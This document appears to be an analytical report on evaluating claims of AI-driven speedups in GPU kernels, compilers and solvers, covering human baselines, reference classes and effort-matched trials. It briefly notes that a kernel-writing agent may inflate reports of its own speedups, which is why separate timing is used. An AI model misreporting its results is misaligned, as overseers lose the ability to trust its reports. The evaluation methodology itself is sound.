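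If a fault affects 5% of random inputs, three random tests will miss it 86% of the time. An evaluator would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of catching it. Running that many on every candidate would slow the search, but running them once on the winner is usually practical.

Whoever wrote the code should not supply the final timing. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes the company's own kernel-writing system, in which a separate agent applies each change to a clean copy of the program and times it against the original. This protects against inflated reports from the agent that wrote the change, but AMD designed both agents and chose the baseline, so an outside evaluator should still repeat the measurement.

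Timing a system's released kernels can confirm that those kernels are fast, but a claim about the system's ability to produce fast kernels needs a fresh run on new targets. Chen and colleagues timed nine released kernels from another agent system, KDA-0.5, and found an average speedup of 1.29x over open-source libraries. When they rebuilt the system from its public description and ran it with Claude Fable 5.1, its kernels averaged 0.91x. The original developers had not published their model or how much computing they used, which may explain the difference.

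### Ranking kernels by the time they can save

AMD chooses which kernels to optimize by multiplying each one's share of GPU time by its expected speedup. This rule can put them in the wrong order. A kernel that takes 50% of the time and could run 1.1x as fast scores 0.55, while one that takes 10% and could run 5x as fast scores 0.50. But the first would save 4.5% of the total time and the second would save 8%. Multiplying the share by 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the expected speedup, gives the right order.

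AMD then tests each change in a running language-model server, which is the right final measurement. It reports throughput gains of 25% to 108% on five models. For the model that gained 96%, AMD names one matrix multiplication kernel as the bottleneck. If the whole gain came from speeding up that kernel, the kernel must have taken at least 49% of the original running time. The system replaced a kernel written in Triton with one in another AMD-supported language, so an evaluator should check whether an existing library kernel would have achieved much of the same gain.

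### Proposed baselines

The table gives a starting point for step 5. "Typical" is an average or median, and "upper" is among the largest gains in the record, not a limit on what people can do. The rows cover different intervals, so an evaluator should compare a claim with a row that covers a similar interval.

| Class | Typical gain | Upper range | Interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
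| Compiler, whole set of programs | 1.01x to 1.04x | 1.08x | 1 year | good: several independent tests |
| Compiler, one program out of dozens | about 1.01x | 2.4x | 1 to 2 years | good: independent tests |
| Graphics driver, average over about 15 games | 1.05x to 1.10x | 1.9x in one game | about 4 months | fair: other updates can interfere |
| Linux, basic operations | most became slower | about 1.2x from one change | 7 years | good, but only one study on Intel chips |
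| Merged patch, on a workload written to show the gain | 2.2x to 2.3x | 20x or more | one patch, hours unknown | fair: many patches, no failed attempts |
| Merged patch, on existing tests | 1.12x | 8.2x | one patch, hours unknown | weak: the median gain vanished in a rerun |
| Mixed-integer solvers | 1.23x | not available | 1 year, averaged over 19 | fair: old solvers fail on many problems |
| New GPU, whole inference system | 1.71x | 2.77x | 6 months | weak: four results chosen by the manufacturer |
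| New GPU, training, first year | 1.56x | 2.02x | 11 months | fair: five benchmarks, manufacturer's tables |
| Same GPU and benchmarks, second year | 1.16x | 1.33x | 12 months | fair: same source |
| GPU kernel not yet tuned for its chip | 1.5x to 2x | 3.0x | 12 to 14 months | fair: developers' own tests |
| GPU kernel at 70% of peak speed or more | 1.07x | 1.12x | months | weak: one kernel, 24 cases |
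| NanoGPT speedrun, one record | 1.05x | at least 1.3x | about 9 days | good: public record, some late entries used AI |

The choice of row matters when a claim fits more than one. For example, a 2x compiler gain is within the human record for one program but far beyond it for a whole collection of programs.

### Where a 2x gain in six months would rank

The row for new GPUs is based on four results for NVIDIA's GB300: 2.77x, 1.68x, 1.52x and 1.21x. Suppose an AI system doubled the speed of a whole inference system on a similarly new chip in six months. Speedups multiply, so the comparison uses natural logarithms, which are 1.02, 0.52, 0.42 and 0.19 for the four GB300 results.

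The mean of the logarithms is 0.537, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 1.71x, and their standard deviation is 0.35. The claimed 2x gain has a logarithm of 0.693, which is (0.693 − 0.537)/0.35, or about 0.45, standard deviations above the mean. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, this is the 67th percentile, and about a third of comparable efforts would do at least as well.

Four points can't support much more than that. Even if they were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the percentile would run from about the 27th to the 93rd, and the interval for the geometric mean would run from 0.98x to 2.98x.

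The four results are also not a random sample, because NVIDIA chose to publish them and they cover two tests on each of two models, all on one type of chip. Without the 2.77x result, which came from NVIDIA's partner Nebius, the same calculation puts a 2x gain at the 97th percentile. Adding Lambda's gain of up to 1.09x on the B200 to the original four puts it at the 75th. An evaluator can say only that manufacturers sometimes exceed 2x in six months on a new chip.

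The choice of reference class affects the result more than the arithmetic does. NVIDIA reports four gains of 1.05x to 1.14x for the older H100 and H200 between two MLPerf inference rounds in 2024. Compared with those results, a 2x gain would be about 16 standard deviations above the mean. That figure is unreliable because all four results came from one model in one short period. The H100 gained 1.5x on the same model over a full year, so most of its improvement came after that round.

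Software for an older chip can also have plenty of room for improvement. Park's *AITER Analysis* cites a benchmark in which language-model throughput on AMD's MI300X, a 2023 chip, nearly doubled between December 2025 and January 2026. Park credits much of the gain to a new kernel library. The figure is second-hand, but it is a reason to consider the software's age when choosing the reference class.

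### A claim worked through

Suppose a developer announces that an AI system made a set of kernels 2.32x as fast. That was MaxKernel's average speedup over Google's XLA compiler on eight TPU operations. Suppose also that such kernels take 10% of a workload's running time, which is an assumption, since the MaxKernel paper gives no such share. The time saved is

0.10 × (1 − 1/2.32) = 5.7%,

which makes the whole workload 1.06x as fast.

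Manufacturers' teams regularly report gains of this size from a single optimization. NVIDIA lists changes worth 4%, 5% and 8% in its account of training DeepSeek-V3. The changes behind the 5% gain included work on the router, which assigns tokens to experts. Engineers merged several of the router's kernels and switched from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which made those kernels 5x as fast. That speedup was more than twice the AI system's, but all the changes in the set together gained only 5%.

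A stronger baseline makes the measured speedup smaller. MaxKernel's speedup over expert-written kernels was only 1.11x to 1.15x. If those expert kernels took 10% of the workload's run time, replacing them would save 1.0% to 1.3% of the total.

The eight operations are also a small part of the test. Wang and colleagues ran MaxKernel on 50 tasks and made 34 of them faster. They counted slowdowns as 1x, as step 6 recommends, and got a geometric mean of 1.62x, so the 34 successes must have averaged about 2.0x. These figures come from the best of five runs per task. A typical single run sped up 22 tasks, with an average of 1.39x over all 50. Without feedback from running its code, the underlying model sped up only six, even when the researchers kept the best of 100 answers for each task.

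The size of the gain is therefore routine, so the claim has to rest on the system's cost, development time and autonomy. The evidence on autonomy is good, because the system planned, tested and tuned these kernels without human help. Wang and colleagues also write that it dramatically reduces developer effort, but they report neither the cost of the runs nor the hours the experts spent. If the system did a specialist's month of work in one night, it would be remarkable even if its kernels ran only as fast as the specialist's.

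### When the human baseline includes AI

By 2026, many of the engineers whose work makes up the record of human optimization were using AI, so recent entries are a poor guide to what people achieve without it.

OpenAI's *How NVIDIA engineers and researchers build with Codex* (2026) says that 40,000 NVIDIA employees have access to the coding agent Codex and that engineers use it as their default tool for complex work. NVIDIA has reported that more than 10,000 employees were using it, including people in legal and marketing. According to TechRadar, Cursor, which sells a rival tool, claims that more than 30,000 NVIDIA engineers commit three times as much code as before. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Cursor all have products to promote, and none of these figures shows how much AI contributed to any particular kernel.

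AMD's chief technology officer writes in *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* (2026) that the company also uses agents in software, firmware and parts of chip design. AMD wants them to help raise engineering productivity tenfold over time, and it has agreed with Anthropic to use Claude to speed up work on ROCm, its GPU software. AMD's *ROCm 10.0* announces a release that includes Hyperloom, an agent system that AMD says cuts weeks of manual optimization to hours.

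Complaints are also evidence of use. In April 2026, PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reported that one of AMD's AI leaders no longer trusted Claude with complex engineering after changes in February, which suggests that this person had been relying on it.

AI laboratories also use AI for performance work. SemiAnalysis reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD chips. Hume writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that Anthropic's performance engineers still have plenty to do, but more of their work is now difficult debugging, system design, checking correctness and simplifying Claude's code.

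Most of these accounts appeared after the GB300 results of April 2026, so they don't prove that AI contributed to those gains. But they make it likely enough that an evaluator shouldn't treat the 1.71x average as the work of people alone. If AI did contribute, that average is too high a baseline for measuring what AI adds, and it will make an AI system's result look more ordinary than it is.

The right baseline depends on the question. A company deciding whether to buy an optimization agent should compare it with what its engineers achieve now, including any help they get from their current AI tools. Someone asking whether AI has replaced human skill needs a record of people working without AI.

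### Records from before 2023

The simplest remedy is to use older records, because few engineers could have had much help from language models before 2023. The A100 training results, the comparisons of Linux versions, the 19-year solver study and the first FlashAttention all come from that period, and their results are already available.

The closest early match to the GB300 is the H100, which gained 1.07x to 1.54x on inference tests in its first seven months, up to April 2023. A 2x gain in six months would exceed all of those results but rank only at the 67th percentile among the GB300's. Some of the difference may come from AI, but the tests also changed. DeepSeek-R1 was a new and complicated model when the GB300 first ran it, while the H100 started with older, simpler benchmarks that engineers had already tuned on earlier chips.

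This problem will get worse as new chips and models move further from the conditions of 2022, and nobody can collect more results from that period. Old records are therefore most useful for software that has changed slowly, such as compilers and solvers, and least useful for operations that did not exist in 2022.

### Effort-matched trials

An effort-matched comparison gives people and AI systems the same task, baseline and budget. Anthropic has run a similar comparison as a hiring test. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 applicants have optimized a program for a simulated AI chip. The simulator counts clock cycles exactly, so timing noise can't affect the score.

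Hume reports that Claude Opus 4 beat almost all applicants within the original four-hour limit. Hume then made the test harder and cut the limit to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicant's score. The table gives the results on the two-hour version, where fewer cycles are better.

| Attempt | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session; about equal to the best applicant in two hours | 1,790 |
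| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in a more intensive set-up | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in that set-up | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved set-up | 1,363 |

In the ordinary session, Claude first stopped because it believed it had reached the limit of the memory system. It found a way around this only after Hume told it what cycle count was possible. An applicant without that hint would have been at a disadvantage, although Claude's later two-hour result of 1,579 cycles was better still. The best applicant had also relied heavily on Claude 4, so the comparison was between an AI system and a person using an older one.

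The ranking changed when people had more time. The fastest human solution without a time limit was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved when Hume wrote. Much stronger models have appeared since, so people may have lost that lead, but the result still shows why a trial should report scores at several time limits, such as two hours, one day and one week. People typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, which matters much less in a longer test.

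A trial that fixes only calendar time can also hide differences in the resources agents use, because agents can work on many kernels at once. In the FastKernels tests, five agents together processed 41.9 billion tokens. Oliaro and colleagues recorded 1,763 agent-hours for Claude Code, 2,512 and 2,234 for two specialized kernel agents, and 321 for Codex, whose results on individual kernels were comparable.

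On a set of heavily used kernels that engineers had already tuned, AMD reports average speedups of 1.30x after 47 minutes, 1.33x after 70 minutes and 1.51x after 104 minutes. Nobody has published a comparable curve of speedup over time for engineers working on the same kernels, so the figures show that more computing helps but not how many human hours the system saves.

A good trial would randomly assign engineers to work with or without AI, and would also run the AI system alone on the same code. METR's uplift study used random assignment, but both of its groups had AI. A trial needs an unaided group to measure what people do alone, though engineers who have used AI for several years may be out of practice without it.

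Such trials also need more people than a pilot usually has. Suppose the logarithms of engineers' speedups have a standard deviation of 0.35, as in the GB300 results. A trial would then need about 12 engineers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5x, and about 58 per group for a difference of 1.2x. With several days of work per person, the larger trial would be expensive, but a company that spends billions of dollars on chips could afford it.

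### Records of who did what

An easier remedy is to record how people and AI systems divide the work. Shui and colleagues published such a record for their contest entry. People directed the search and decided which kernels to keep, while the agents wrote the kernels, interpreted the profiles and suggested further experiments.

This record shows that agents did most of the programming, but it doesn't show how much the agents and the people each contributed to the result, because one suggestion from a person can matter more than a thousand lines of code. The gap between the team's guided and automatic kernels is better evidence of the value of human guidance, though the two systems differed in other ways.

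A useful log would include every target attempted, each human message and hint, the hours people spent directing and checking the work, the models and tokens used, the GPU time, and any expert code the agent could read. Developers could collect most of this automatically, and this would make new manufacturer records far more useful as baselines. Because developers have an incentive to leave out failed attempts, an outside evaluator should choose some targets in advance.

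An effort-matched trial is the best evidence for a claim that an AI system outperforms unaided people. Without one, an evaluator can fall back on records from before 2023. Logs are the most practical way to judge how much human work went into a particular result, but they can't show what the team would have done without AI.

### Does the record only reflect how many engineers worked on the problem?

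One objection to historical baselines is that past gains depended on how many engineers a company assigned, not on how much improvement was possible. NVIDIA might have improved the GB300 faster with twice as many engineers, and would probably have improved it more slowly with only five.

The objection is right that a base rate measures what engineering organizations have delivered with the staff they chose to pay for, not the limit of human ability. For many claims, what organizations have delivered is the right comparison, because someone who says that AI now does the work of a kernel team is talking about what such teams deliver.

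For a claim that AI goes beyond what people could do, the hardware limit is a better guide, because it doesn't depend on staffing. An evaluator can calculate how much of the possible time saving each side achieved. If a kernel runs at a fraction u of the limit and a new version runs at a fraction v, the new version has achieved

(1/u − 1/v) / (1/u − 1)

of the possible saving. FlashAttention-2 raised the best speed on the A100 from about 40% of the chip's peak to 73%, which is 75% of the possible saving. AVO's average gain of 3% over FlashAttention-4, starting from about 71%, is only 10% of it. These are rough figures, because the peak rates come from favorable inputs and no real kernel reaches 100%. AVO's kernel was also harder to improve, since the easier savings had already gone.

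Staffing probably explains many of the largest AI speedups, such as the contest gains of 13x to 30x on newer operations that nobody had tuned well. But if those operations were slow because engineers lacked time, a system that supplies cheap engineering work is valuable even when each of its gains is ordinary. ITPro's *AMD expands its software stack with Rocm.ai* quotes an AMD executive who says that one developer put 14,000 models through Hyperloom, which previously would have been "impossible to imagine, even with a large team". The quotation gives no speedups, and AMD is promoting its own product. An evaluator could test the staffing explanation by picking several neglected operations at random and giving a skilled engineer a week on each. If the engineer matched most of the AI system's speedups, the system's advantage would be its cost and capacity, and the evaluator could estimate its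 value from the engineer's wages.
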